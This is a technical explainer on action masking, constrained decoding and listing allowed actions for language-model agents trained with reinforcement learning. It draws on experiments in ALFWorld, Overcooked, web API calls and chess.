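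The mismatch can also disable PPO's limit on how far the policy moves. The ratio of an action's new probability to its old one should be 1 before the first update. Suppose the code records the masked probability, 1/3, when the agent acts, but computes the unmasked one, 1/4, for the update. The ratio then starts at 0.75. With $\epsilon = 0.2$, a good action's probability can rise until the ratio reaches 1.2, which corresponds to an unmasked probability of 0.4. This is a 60% increase instead of the intended 20%. With two valid cells out of 576, all equally likely at first, the unmasked probability of a good choice could rise from 0.17% to 60% before the limit took effect. How far this explains the results in μRTS depends on which probability the code recorded.

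The same error can arise in training language models even when nobody is trying to block invalid actions. Developers often discard unlikely tokens during generation. With top-k sampling, for example, the model chooses only among the $k$ most likely tokens. If the update then uses probabilities over the whole vocabulary, the policy that generated the text and the policy being updated have different sets of possible actions. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the technical report on a large open model, describes this mismatch as a cause of unstable training. The developers fixed it by saving the set of tokens the model could choose from at each point and applying the same restriction during the update. A developer who masks an agent's commands also needs to save each mask and apply it during the update.

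### Scoring commands with a language model

A language model outputs probabilities for individual tokens, not for whole commands such as "open the microwave", so masking complete commands requires a way to compute command probabilities from token probabilities.

Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, do this with a method called GLAM. The model doesn't write a command at all. Instead, the software takes each command $a$ on a list $\mathcal{A}$ and computes how likely the model would be to write it after the prompt $s$. This is the product of the probabilities of the command's tokens, $w_1$ to $w_m$:

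$$p(a \mid s) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(w_j \mid s, w_1, \dots, w_{j-1})$$

The software then rescales these numbers so that they add up to 1 over the list, and draws a command at random in proportion:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{p(a \mid s)}{\sum_{a' \in \mathcal{A}} p(a' \mid s)}$$

This is equivalent to masking every text that isn't on the list. PPO uses the same rescaled probabilities for its updates, which avoids the mismatch described above.

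Carta and colleagues trained the 780-million-parameter model Flan-T5 in a text version of the grid world BabyAI. The agent had six commands, such as `turn left` and `pick up`, and tasks such as fetching an object or unlocking a door. It succeeded 80% of the time after 250,000 steps and 90% after about 600,000. A network of the same design without language pretraining stayed below 20% even after 1.5 million steps. Both agents chose from a fixed list of commands, so the difference is due to Flan-T5's pretraining and doesn't measure the benefit of the list.

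They also varied the length of the list on a simple navigation task, using three, six or nine commands, only three of which were useful. The extra ones included `sleep` and `think`. List length made no difference to the pretrained model, while the other agents learned more slowly with longer lists. Nine commands is still far fewer than the 49 in the ALFWorld prompt from the previous section.

GLAM's list is also less strict than a true mask. The six commands are the same at every step, so the agent can't produce a malformed output but can still try to pick something up when nothing is in front of it. Preventing that would require a new list for each state.

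### Correcting the bias towards short commands

Multiplying token probabilities favors short commands, because each additional token multiplies the total by a number below 1. Suppose a model gives every word a probability of 0.5. "Serve the dish" has three words and scores $0.5^3 = 0.125$. "Put the tomato on the cutting board" has seven and scores $0.5^7$, or about 0.008. The first command is 16 times as likely only because it is shorter.

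Carta and colleagues largely avoided this problem because their commands were all about the same length. Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *True Knowledge Comes from Practice*, correct for it in a method called TWOSOME. They take the logarithm of the command's probability and divide it by the number of words $W(a)$, which is the same as replacing $p(a \mid s)$ with

$$p(a \mid s)^{1/W(a)}$$

In the example above, both commands now score 0.5.

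One published example gives token probabilities from LLaMA-7B, an early open model, in a cooking game called Overcooked. At one point the agent is holding an unchopped tomato and should put it on the cutting board. The model gives "put" a probability of 11.4% as the first word and "serve" only 3.0%. Multiplying the token probabilities over the whole command reduces this lead from almost four to one to less than two to one, with scores of 0.0051 for putting the tomato on the board and 0.0027 for serving the dish.

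With the correction, the first score becomes $0.0051^{1/7} \approx 0.47$ and the second becomes $0.0027^{1/3} \approx 0.14$. The table shows the resulting probabilities and those from dividing by the number of tokens instead of words.

| Command | Words | No correction | Per token | Per word |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| put the tomato on the cutting board | 7 | 57.7% | 46.6% | 56.7% |
| serve the dish | 3 | 31.3% | 20.7% | 16.9% |
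| take the bowl | 3 | 7.7% | 14.6% | 10.6% |
| pick up the tomato | 4 | 3.3% | 17.7% | 15.7% |
| chop nothing | 2 | 0.0% | 0.5% | 0.1% |

The correction nearly halves the chance of serving the dish too early. Tan and colleagues explain that this matters for training because an agent that often serves the wrong dish right after picking up the tomato may learn to avoid picking it up, and then the agent can never finish the salad.

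A drawback of the correction is that it also makes the probabilities more even. The chance of picking up the tomato, which the agent is already holding, rises from 3.3% to 15.7%. The correction can also make the right command less likely when that command is short. Two steps into the task, with the tomato on the board, the probability of "chop the tomato" is 37.9% without the correction and 26.3% with it.

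Dividing by words works better than dividing by tokens because a model can split one word into several tokens. LLaMA-7B splits "chop" into "ch" and "op", and once it has written "ch", "op" is almost certain. Counting "op" as a full step inflates the average.

Tan and colleagues trained agents on two recipes in Overcooked and two tasks in VirtualHome, a simulated house. With either correction, all the agents finished with a 100% success rate. Without one, the average was 67% on one task in each environment, which fits two successful runs out of three, and 100% on the other two. The argument for counting words instead of tokens is therefore that agents learned the recipes faster. None of these agents was penalized for invalid actions, and the only reward in VirtualHome was 1 point for completing the task.

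Scoring also makes it easy to change the list of actions, because TWOSOME needs only the text of a new command, without the new output that a conventional network would require. After learning to heat a pancake, the agent succeeded every time at six new tasks, including heating a pizza and washing clothes.

### What the list costs

This protection depends on the quality of the list. Tan and colleagues included "Chop nothing" on the list in Overcooked to make a fair comparison with a conventional PPO agent, which had the same useless options. Leaving out a necessary action is worse, because the agent can never discover it. Some environments, like the image version of ALFWorld, provide no list.

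Some actions can't be listed. WebShop's buttons are easy to list, but its search box accepts any text. In *Reinforcing Language Agents via Policy Optimization with Action Decomposition*, Wen, Wan and colleagues (2024) built a data science environment where each action is a piece of code up to 128 tokens long, so they had to leave TWOSOME out of the comparison. They instead gave code that failed to run a penalty of −1, and working code a score between 0 and 1 for the quality of its predictions.

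The wording of the commands matters as well. Tan and colleagues found that leaving out "the" in "pick up the tomato" made "tomato" extremely unlikely, and they rewrote some commands by hand to suit the situation. Training doesn't remove this sensitivity. When Carta and colleagues replaced the commands with synonyms after training, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", the success rate fell by 87%, to 12%.

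The model has to score every command on the list before each step, so computation grows with the length of the list. With 49 commands and 50 steps, one ALFWorld episode would require up to 2,450 scores, and a GRPO group of eight attempts would require up to 19,600. Carta and colleagues divided the scoring among several copies of the model running in parallel, which saves time but not computation. They say they used only one environment and fairly small models because of the computation required. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that training a small conventional PPO agent from scratch is far faster than their method and takes far less computation.

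Wen and colleagues also object that treating a command as a single unit makes it unclear which words deserve the credit. Suppose "walk to kitchen" succeeds and the other two available commands name different rooms. An update that raises the probability of the whole command might mostly strengthen "walk to", which doesn't help the agent choose a room. Rescaling over the list solves the problem here, because all three commands begin with the same words, so the probability of those words cancels out and only the room's name affects the result. The objection is stronger when commands differ in several places. Their method gives each token separate credit, and in Overcooked and VirtualHome it learned faster than TWOSOME and did at least as well in the end.

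Written reasoning is harder to accommodate. GLAM and TWOSOME score commands directly after the prompt, so the model writes no reasoning before acting. This may hurt performance, since Zhai and colleagues' agent did worse in ALFWorld without written reasoning. A designer could let the model reason freely in writing and score the commands afterwards. But the probability of a command would then depend on the reasoning before it, and summing over every possible chain of thought is infeasible. The update would also have to combine the probability of a long, unmasked text with that of a short, masked command, which is the balancing problem that Zhai and colleagues handled with their factor $\lambda$.

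Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *OLIVIA* that the two steps can at least work together once a model is in use. Their agent writes its reasoning, and the software then reads the model's hidden state, the list of numbers computed just before the model would name a tool. A small added layer turns these numbers into a score for each tool still available, and the agent uses the tool with the highest score. This takes less computation than GLAM's approach, because the model processes the text once, however many tools there are. The added layer learns from feedback on each choice, with a bonus for tools it has little information about, and Yu and colleagues report better results than with ordinary prompting on four sets of tool-use tasks. But the language model stays fixed, so the method doesn't address how to train the reasoning and the masked choice together.

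The most common approach, according to Yang and colleagues, avoids these drawbacks by leaving the whole vocabulary available, about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3, and using rewards to steer the model towards useful output. Alternatively, a mask can restrict the model one token at a time, which removes the need to score every command.

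## Constraining the text token by token

With constrained decoding, the model writes a single command instead of scoring a list of commands. Before each token, software works out which tokens could still lead to an acceptable command and blocks the rest.

### A tool call, one token at a time

Suppose that the kitchen agent sends its commands as tool calls, short structured messages that a program can read directly:

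`{"action":"open","target":"microwave 1"}`

This one is in JSON, a common format for data with named fields. A schema lists the fields and their permitted values. Here `action` must be `go`, `open`, `take` or `heat`, and `target` must be an object in the kitchen. The software turns the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which texts are acceptable.

Say the model has written `{"action":"` and is about to choose the next token. The probabilities in this table are made up.

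| Next token | Model's probability | Fits the grammar | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `open` | 0.45 | Yes | 0.75 |
| `use` | 0.30 | No | 0 |
| `heat` | 0.15 | Yes | 0.25 |
| `turn` | 0.10 | No | 0 |

A checking program, which Maninger, Chemnitz and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations*, call a completion engine, rejects `use` and `turn`. The two remaining tokens have a total probability of 0.60, so the software divides each by 0.60 and then draws one at random. In symbols, if $M$ is the set of permitted tokens after the text $y_{<t}$,

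$$\pi_G(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) = \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\,\mathbf{1}\{y_t \in M\}}{\sum_{v \in M}\pi(v \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

where $x$ is the prompt. If the model draws `open`, the next few tokens have to spell out `","target":"`, and the model has no real choice until it reaches the object's name. A token like `micro` is permitted there because `microwave 1` begins with it. The test is always whether some continuation would complete the text correctly.

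The model can produce the token that ends the reply only after the closing brace. Alpay and Senturk (2026), in *Attention Meets Reachability*, prove that every output ending with this token fits the grammar. The proof doesn't cover replies cut off by a length limit, which can still be malformed.

How a developer writes a grammar affects its speed but not its masks. Alpay and Senturk compare two grammars that both accept any string of the letters a and b. One adds a letter at a time, and the work per letter stays constant. The other builds strings by joining two shorter ones. With the second grammar, an engine that records every possible way to split a 100-letter string would record 166,650 splits, even though both letters are permitted at every step.

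### What a grammar can check

The fixed grammar above rules out malformed outputs and invented object names but still allows many inadmissible actions. For example, the agent can try to open the microwave from across the room, because the schema contains no information about where the agent is.

To exclude those as well, the software has to rebuild the grammar at every step from the environment's list of admissible commands. It can arrange the list as a trie, a tree in which each branch is a permitted next token. With the 49 commands in the ALFWorld prompt, the first token would have to begin one of them, and each later token would narrow the choice. This method requires the same list as scoring, so it fails in the same cases.

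Providers of commercial models offer the fixed kind of constraint. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, adding `strict: true` to a tool's definition uses constrained decoding to guarantee that the model's inputs to that tool match its JSON schema. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* states that the guarantee also covers the tool's name. OpenAI's `strict` setting does the same for a function's arguments on supported models. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* explains that the company's older JSON mode ensures valid JSON but not that the JSON fits the schema. AWS documents the strict setting for models on its Bedrock service. Both Anthropic and OpenAI support only part of the JSON Schema language, so a developer may have to check some rules separately.

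These guarantees cover names, fields and types. An agent can pass all of those checks and still book a meeting for the wrong day.

Maninger and colleagues measured the effect of such checks. They had models write JavaScript that calls web APIs, the interfaces through which programs use online services such as Slack and Google Calendar. These services publish machine-readable specifications, which the researchers converted automatically into constraints. Once the model has chosen a type of request, it can write only addresses that accept that type. It can then use only the parameters defined for that address, and it can't close the list until it has included all the required ones.

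The constraint eliminated illegal addresses, request types and arguments in every model tested with it. On 395 synthetic tasks, it also raised the share of correct calls by an average of 209%, to 28%, when the model wrote the whole call, and by 143%, to 57%, when the address was already in place. On 28 tasks from real code, the gains were 69% for whole calls and 18% with the address in place. Part of the improvement on whole calls came from models that had produced no working code without the constraint.

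Even so, in the synthetic tasks that supplied the address, about 85% of the constrained calls ran but only 57% were correct, so more than a quarter followed the specification but did the wrong thing. Without the constraint, 98% of the code ran. Maninger and colleagues suggest that the constraint may have lowered this share by distorting the token probabilities. Their unoptimised checker also slowed one model from about 30 tokens per second to between 7 and 10, although they note that faster engines can reduce the overhead to almost zero.

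### How masking distorts the choice

In the earlier example, the agent is at an open fridge that contains a bowl, a pan, a plate and a potato but no egg. The software masks every token that doesn't begin or continue an admissible command. Suppose the model gives `take` a probability of 0.6 and `go` a probability of 0.4. After `take`, its most likely next words are `egg 1`, and it gives a probability of only 0.1 to anything that is actually in the fridge. After `go`, it always names a real place.

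The mask permits both `take` and `go` as the first token, because `take bowl 1 from fridge 1` and `go to countertop 2` are both admissible. It therefore changes nothing at the first token, and the agent writes `take` 60% of the time. The mask blocks `egg` only after the agent has written `take`, so the agent has to pick up a bowl, a pan, a plate or a potato.

Without masking, the model would produce a valid command beginning with `take` in $0.6 \times 0.1 = 6\%$ of attempts and one beginning with `go` in 40%, so `take` would begin $0.06/0.46$, or 13%, of its valid commands. Masking raises this share to 60%. Alpay and Senturk prove the general point with a similar example, in which the model selects a token 40% of the time under masking, although the token's share of the valid outputs is about 6%.

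An exact correction would have to look ahead. Let $h(v)$ be the probability that the model, after writing token $v$, would reach a valid ending without any help from the mask. The correct probability is then

$$p^*(v) = \frac{p(v)\,h(v)}{\sum_w p(w)\,h(w)}$$

which gives 0.13 for `take`. The difficulty is $h$, because computing it means adding up the probabilities of every valid continuation, and for most grammars there are far too many. A developer could instead let the model write freely and discard invalid commands until a valid one appears. This samples from exactly the right distribution, and in the fridge example it takes about 2.2 attempts on average. But a model that produces a valid output once in a thousand attempts would need a thousand.

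GLAM produces exactly this distribution by scoring every command and rescaling over whole commands, which avoids the distortion. This is practical when the list of commands is short.

Exact rescaling can do worse than a token-by-token mask because it keeps the bias towards short commands. If the Overcooked agent could only put the tomato on the board or serve the dish, it would choose correctly 79% of the time with a token-by-token mask and 65% of the time with exact rescaling.

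In the fridge example, the mask causes a further problem for an agent. Without it, `take egg 1 from fridge 1` would have failed and left the room unchanged. Instead, the agent picks up the wrong object, a bowl, and the record shows no invalid action.

### Training under the mask

Reinforcement learning can deal with the distortion without looking ahead. If `take` keeps leading to useless bowls, the agent earns less reward after writing it, and training makes the agent write it less often. For this reason, *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) trains language models on outputs sampled under a grammar, although its tasks involve a single reply and no environment.

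There are three tasks. In the first, the model translates English into glosses, written labels for the signs of a sign language, from a vocabulary of 16,120. In the second, it assigns a scientific abstract to a field and subfield. In the third, it extracts names of people, places and organisations from a sentence into a JSON object. The grammar guarantees a valid answer every time, so a reward for validity would be useless. Nor does the method use correct answers. A frozen copy of the original model scores each output $y$ for input $x$ in both directions:

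$$r = (1-\lambda)\,\frac{R_{\text{direct}}}{\sigma_{\text{direct}}} + \lambda\,\frac{R_{\text{reverse}}}{\sigma_{\text{reverse}}}$$

Here $R_{\text{direct}}$ is the average log-probability of the output's tokens given the input, and $R_{\text{reverse}}$ is that of the input's tokens given the output. The two constants $\sigma$ put them on the same scale, and $\lambda$ is normally 0.5. For each input, the model samples three outputs and generates a fourth with beam search, which extends several promising partial outputs in parallel. The advantage of each output is its reward minus the average reward of the other three.

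The table compares the trained Llama models with the originals under the same grammar. Greedy decoding takes the most likely permitted token at each step. Scores are out of 100.

| Task | Model size | Original, greedy | Original, beam search | Trained, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glosses | 1B | 34.2 | 39.0 | 57.0 |
| | 3B | 62.8 | 66.3 | 68.6 |
| | 8B | 61.1 | 63.2 | 75.4 |
| Classification | 1B | 38.4 | 38.5 | 39.4 |
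| | 3B | 44.2 | 45.7 | 49.2 |
| | 8B | 47.8 | 51.2 | 56.0 |
| Names | 1B | 43.5 | 59.0 | 57.8 |
| | 3B | 68.1 | 81.9 | 81.2 |
| | 8B | 75.2 | 85.7 | 78.7 |

Training beat greedy decoding in every case, by 9.8 points on average. It beat beam search on two tasks and lost to it on names. With the smallest model, Tuccio and colleagues also tried a sampling method that corrects the distortion from local masking and generates ten times as much text. On classification this method scored 44.2, against 40.0 for training, but on glosses it scored 30.2, below plain greedy decoding. The method also weighs candidates by the reverse score, so these results don't isolate the effect of the correction, but they don't support the idea that correcting the distortion is enough.

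The reward could still make a model worse even when the grammar kept every output valid. When Tuccio and colleagues trained the largest model on the reverse reward alone, its score on names fell from 75.2 to 59.7.

GrammarRL is good evidence that reinforcement learning works on constrained outputs, but weaker evidence for applying the constraint during training, because Tuccio and colleagues didn't compare it with a model trained without the grammar and constrained only afterwards. They also note that a new grammar requires retraining. An agent's set of admissible commands changes at every step, so the agent would have to learn across many grammars at once.

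#### Using the same mask in the update

Tuccio and colleagues use the mask when sampling but not when computing the probabilities for the update. Their reason is that rescaling hides how unlikely an output was. Suppose only one token is permitted and the model gives it a probability of 0.1. After masking, its probability is 1 and can't go higher, so the model learns nothing about that token from an update with the mask. An update without the mask can raise the 0.1, so that the model depends less on the mask.

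This works in GrammarRL because its loss never divides a new probability by an old one. PPO and the usual form of GRPO do, so both are exposed to the mismatch described in the previous section. The mismatch weakens the limit on updates after a good outcome, and it can also prevent learning from a bad one. If the code recorded the masked probability of 1 and computes 0.1 for the update, the ratio starts at 0.1. That is already below the lower limit of 0.8, so PPO makes no update for that token after a bad outcome.

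*Luna-TTS Family Technical Report* (2026) describes a speech generator, trained with a version of GRPO, that avoids the mismatch by applying the same validity constraints during token generation and when the probabilities are recomputed. The software can save the mask, which needs only one bit per vocabulary token (16 kilobytes for Llama 3's 128,000 tokens), or rebuild it later from the text and the list of admissible commands.

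Different parts of an agent's reply may need different treatment. In *Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (2026), a conversational agent first picks a strategy from a fixed set of labels and then writes a sentence. The training code computes the label's old and new probabilities over the same trie, and the sentence's over the whole vocabulary. The loss excludes formatting tokens that the software inserted, since the model didn't choose them. The same division would suit an agent that reasons freely and then writes a command under a token mask.

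### Whether strict formats harm reasoning

Evidence from 2026 suggests that strict formats do make a model reason worse, but that most of the harm does not come from the mask. Many developers hesitate to constrain a model because they expect this harm and blame the mask for it.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) tested six open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They asked for answers in free text or in one of four formats, including JSON, and ran each format with and without a mask. Average accuracy was 61.5% in free text, 57.3% when the prompt asked for a format, and 55.7% when a mask also enforced it. Most of the loss therefore came from asking for a format. 71% of the formatted answers were shorter than the free-text ones, and right answers most often became wrong where the length changed most.

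Three newer closed models lost little or nothing when the prompt asked for a format. But one of them, gpt-5.4-nano, scored 88.9% on mathematics in free text and about 59 points lower when a mask enforced XML. It filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints." instead of calculating. It did not have this problem with JSON, probably because its developers had trained it for that format.

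*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) defends masking with a proof that it can't lower the probability of the correct answer when the prompt and reasoning are fixed and that answer fits the grammar. Masking divides the probability of each token in the answer by the total probability of the permitted tokens. That total is at most 1, so each token's probability rises or stays the same.

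This is compatible with the distortion described above. Suppose the right command in the fridge example is the one beginning with `go`. Its probability is 40% with or without a mask, so masking does no harm, though exact correction would have raised it to 87%.

Nguyen and colleagues had six models join the last letters of four names. A second model call extracted the answer from the first call's free reasoning, with or without a mask that required exactly four letters. The mask raised every model's accuracy, by 2.8 to 5.8 points. Some of this gain comes from the information in the constraint, since a three-letter answer must be wrong. A list of admissible commands gives an agent the same kind of help.

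The hardest result to reconcile with the proof comes from very small models. Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, asked Qwen2.5-1.5B to turn 200 requests into calendar entries. Every entry fitted the schema whether JSON was requested only in the prompt or a mask enforced the schema, but 91.5% were correct with the prompt alone and only 48.0% with the mask. Of the 104 failures with the mask, 102 were wrong only in the length of the meeting, such as a request for 30 minutes that became 180.

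A mask can't change the output if it blocks nothing the model would have written. Since the unmasked entries were already valid, something else must have differed. The prompt may have changed, or the grammar may have been stricter than the schema about spacing or the order of fields. The experiment doesn't show which, but it does show that a developer can't assume a constraint is harmless because the outputs were valid before. In a broader set of tasks, Ray found that the mask lowered the share of right answers from 19.7% to 11.0%. The share that was both right and usable by a program fell only from 12.0% to 11.0%, because the unmasked models had put many right answers into broken JSON. The smaller drop is more relevant to agents, since an agent's environment responds only to usable actions.

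#### Free reasoning, constrained action

All three groups recommend letting the model reason without a format and constraining only what comes after. Lee and colleagues had models answer in free text and then reformat the answer in a second call. This improved accuracy significantly over answering directly in the format in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in 2. Letting the model think in a hidden scratchpad before answering improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11. Ray's version kept the 91.5% on calendar entries, but only because it repackaged the unmasked outputs.

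The second call roughly doubles the number of tokens, which is a lot for an agent that acts fifty times per episode. Nguyen and colleagues also test a method that needs only one call. The model writes freely until it produces the signal that would normally end its reply. The software then switches the mask on, and the model writes its answer in the required format, adding fewer than 15 tokens. If an agent already puts its command between tags, the opening tag could switch the mask on instead.

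Lee and colleagues caution against extending their results to tool calls, where the constraint is part of what makes the answer correct. Agents also face a problem that exam questions don't, because the mask takes effect only after the reasoning and can block the action the model has just planned. For example, a model that planned to take an egg from the fridge can end up holding a bowl because the mask blocked the egg. The model needs to be given the available actions before it starts to reason so that it can plan around them.

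## Listing the allowed actions in the prompt

Instead of masking invalid actions, a designer can list the allowed actions in the prompt and have a checker penalize any command that isn't on the list. Because no tokens are masked, sampling and the update use the same probabilities, which avoids the mismatch that masking can cause. The model also has the list before it starts to reason, but it can still output commands that aren't on it.

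### ALFWorld and WebShop prompts

Feng and colleagues put the current list of admissible actions in every ALFWorld and WebShop prompt, along with the last two observations and actions. *From Outcomes to Steps* (Liu, Kai and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly identical templates, and a similar one for ScienceWorld, a text environment based on school science experiments.

Besides preventing mistakes, the list gives the agent information about the room. There are two examples in the successful attempt to heat an egg, described in the first section. At step 8 the agent stood at the open microwave with the egg in its hand, but wrote in its reasoning that the egg was on countertop 2. It then noticed `heat egg 1 with microwave 1` on the list and chose it. At step 10 it stood at countertop 1 and wrote that it saw no egg there. It had picked up the egg five steps earlier, and the prompt covered only the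 last two steps. But the list included `move egg 1 to countertop 1`, an action that is possible only if the agent is holding the egg. The list also supplied the exact wording, so the agent didn't have to guess between "move" and "put".

Without the list, the agent would have had to remember what it was carrying, and might have gone back to look for the egg. High scores in ALFWorld therefore don't show that an agent can work out which actions are possible. The scores are still a fair way to compare training methods, since Liu and colleagues gave every method they trained the same prompts. But neither they nor Feng and colleagues report a run without the list, so their results don't show how much the agents' success depends on it.

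Many practical tasks come with a list of tools instead of a list of admissible actions. Liu and colleagues also trained agents on BFCL-v4, a set of function-calling tasks where the prompt describes each available function but not which calls will work at that moment. In one task, the agent moves a report into a folder and later has to search the report. The prompt describes the search function, but the agent has to remember where the file is and enter that folder first. In AppWorld, a set of simulated phone-style applications, the agent even has to look up the functions by running code that prints the documentation.

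### What a list of legal moves is worth in chess

Chess is convenient for measuring the effect of listing allowed actions because a program can generate every legal move in any position. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B with GRPO on chess puzzles, with and without the legal moves in the prompt. A separate chess network scored each move by the probability of winning after it. The models levelled off at 25–30% of puzzles solved when given the list, but learned nothing meaningful without it.

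Hwang and colleagues attribute this to a lack of chess knowledge. They gave six models a position and up to five legal moves, and asked for the resulting position. All six scored 0%. A model that can't track the pieces is unlikely to work out which moves are legal. Training on chess material may supply some of this knowledge. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* also starts from Qwen2.5-7B, and finds that after fine-tuning on chess data, reinforcement learning improves the model's moves and reduces hallucinations as a side effect.

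The comparison overstates the value of knowing which moves are legal, because the list also contained hints. It used standard chess notation, which marks a check with `+` and a checkmate with `#`. One printed prompt lists 44 legal moves, including `Qg7#`, which wins the game immediately. The trained 3-billion-parameter model chose this move after describing it as "direct but risky" in its reasoning. When Hwang and colleagues switched to UCI notation, which gives only the starting and ending squares without these marks, performance fell substantially. They suspect that this is because models have seen less UCI in their training data, but losing the hints could also explain the drop. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

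In *LLM CHESS*, Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues (2025) had models play chess, without training them, against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. By default, the model could request a board drawn in chess symbols, request the list of legal moves, or make a move. The table shows scores over 30 games for two reasoning models from 2025, both at their low-effort setting. A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. FEN is a line of text that encodes the board.

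| What the model could use | Grok 3 Mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Symbol board, list on request | 61.7% | 73.3% |
| Symbol board, list in every prompt | 68.3% | 93.3% |
| Symbol board and list both in every prompt | 71.7% | 96.7% |
| FEN board, list on request | 63.3% | 95.0% |
| FEN board, no list | 36.7% | 86.7% |

The last two rows show the effect of removing the list. Grok 3 Mini lost 8 points out of 30, too many to be chance. o4-mini lost 2.5, which could be chance. Kolasani and colleagues say in their main text that o4-mini improved without the list, but they compare the last row with the first, and those rows also differ in board format. They make the correct comparison in their appendix. The board format affected o4-mini more than the list did.

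Putting the list of allowed actions in every prompt worked better than making the model ask for it, especially for o4-mini, which gained 6 points out of 30. Each request is another chance for the model to make a mistake, and it lost the game if it failed to give a usable reply three times in a row.

Kolasani and colleagues found that models sometimes chose an illegal move even when they had just received a list of the legal ones. Across a larger group of models, 62.1% of the mistakes were malformed outputs and 37.9% were illegal moves. Listing the moves doesn't help when a model writes a paragraph of commentary where the software expects a command, so a checker still has to handle both kinds of failure.

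### Verbalized Action Masking

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *VAM*, combine a list with a penalty and use the list to make the model try new moves. They call the method Verbalized Action Masking, although it contains no mask in the sense used so far: the model can still write any move. The prompt gives the position, all the legal moves, and a second list of allowed moves, which may be shorter. If $M$ is the set of allowed moves, the reward for move $a$ in position $s$ is

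$$r = \begin{cases} \mu(s,a) & \text{if } a \in M \\ -P & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

where $P$ is a fixed penalty. A malformed reply costs the same as a move that isn't allowed. The score $\mu$ comes from Stockfish, a strong chess program, and equals the probability of winning plus half the probability of a draw. A move that leads to a win 50% of the time and a draw 30% of the time scores 0.65.

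A disallowed move also ends the attempt, but this makes no difference here, because each training attempt consists of a single move.

#### Why the model needs a push

GRPO compares several replies to the same prompt, so it can't reinforce a good move that none of them contains. One of Zhang and colleagues' baselines gives an idea of how often this might happen. They had untrained models answer 100,000 positions eight times each, with the legal moves in the prompt, and kept the replies that matched the known solution, which were only 5.7% of those from Qwen2.5-3B and 8.9% of those from Qwen2.5-7B. A random choice among 30 legal moves would be right 3.3% of the time.

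If every position were equally hard, a group of eight replies would include the solution about 38% of the time for the smaller model and about 53% for the larger one. The real percentages are probably lower, because correct answers tend to cluster on easy positions. When a group doesn't include the solution, training can only teach the model which of its inferior moves is least bad.

#### The pruning loop

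Zhang and colleagues address this by shortening the list. The model first gives eight replies with every legal move allowed. If none of them is the move that Stockfish rates highest, the software removes the moves the model just tried from the list and samples eight more replies. The loop ends when the model finds Stockfish's top move or after four rounds. Every round, including the unsuccessful ones, goes into the GRPO update as a separate group.

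Suppose the only piece that can move is a white king on e1, at the edge of the board. It has five legal moves, which Stockfish scores as follows: `e1f2` 0.80, `e1e2` 0.60, `e1d2` 0.50, `e1f1` 0.35 and `e1d1` 0.30. The penalty is 1. These numbers and the replies below are made up.

In round 1 all five moves are allowed, and the model writes only `e1e2` and `e1d2`. The software removes both, which leaves `e1f2`, `e1f1` and `e1d1` for round 2.

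| Round | Move | Allowed | Replies | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `e1e2` | Yes | 6 | 0.60 | +0.58 |
| 1 | `e1d2` | Yes | 2 | 0.50 | −1.73 |
| 2 | `e1f1` | Yes | 6 | 0.35 | +0.23 |
| 2 | `e1f2` | Yes | 1 | 0.80 | +1.15 |
| 2 | `e1e2` | No | 1 | −1 | −2.52 |

Without the loop, training would stop after round 1, which makes the second-best move more likely. In round 2, the model produces the best move, which gets the largest advantage in its group. Round 2 also penalizes `e1e2`, a legal move that round 1 rewarded. The two updates apply to different prompts, so they don't conflict. Together they teach the model to prefer `e1e2` to `e1d2` when both are on the list, and to avoid `e1e2` when it isn't.

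As an unwanted side effect, the penalized reply lowers the average in round 2, which gives the poor move `e1f1` a positive advantage. Pruning makes this more likely because each round removes the model's most probable moves.

The prompt also misleadingly describes the allowed moves as a shortlist of relevant and often promising candidates, but after the first round they are just the moves the model hasn't tried.

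#### Experiments and results

Zhang and colleagues trained the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. They used UCI notation so the list of moves wouldn't show which ones gave check. Their main baseline was ordinary GRPO with the same Stockfish scores and penalty rule. For a second baseline, they fine-tuned each model on its own correct replies, the 5.7% and 8.9% described above.

The first test used 10,000 puzzles from outside the training data. The model had one try at each, and only the published solution counted as correct. With the same training positions and the same total number of attempts, the pruning method beat ordinary GRPO at both model sizes. The 3-billion-parameter model trained with pruning even beat the 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. Pruning and ordinary GRPO both beat fine-tuning.

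This gain measures the combined effect of pruning and a difference in wording, since the baseline prompt has no shortlist and no claim that some moves are promising. A run with the new wording but without pruning would have separated the two effects. The gain doesn't measure the value of listing the legal moves or of the penalty, because the baselines also had the legal moves in their prompts and both methods applied the penalty.

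In the second test, the models played full games against a weak setting of Stockfish and were scored by average centipawn loss. A centipawn is a hundredth of a pawn. If a stronger analysis rates a position at +50 before the model's move and −30 after it, the move loses 80 centipawns. The models trained with pruning lost less per move than the GRPO baselines, but this comparison is weaker because the pruning models had trained on positions from games against Stockfish, while the listed baseline settings include no such opponent. When Zhang and colleagues used pruning with both sources of positions, training on game positions led to better play in full games but worse results on puzzles than training on the fixed set. Some of the advantage in full games may therefore come from the training positions rather than from pruning.

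Neither test measures how well the penalty keeps the model to the listed moves. The puzzle score counts an illegal move and a legal but wrong move as the same failure. In full games, the model had up to three attempts to produce a legal move, and the centipawn loss covers only the moves it played.

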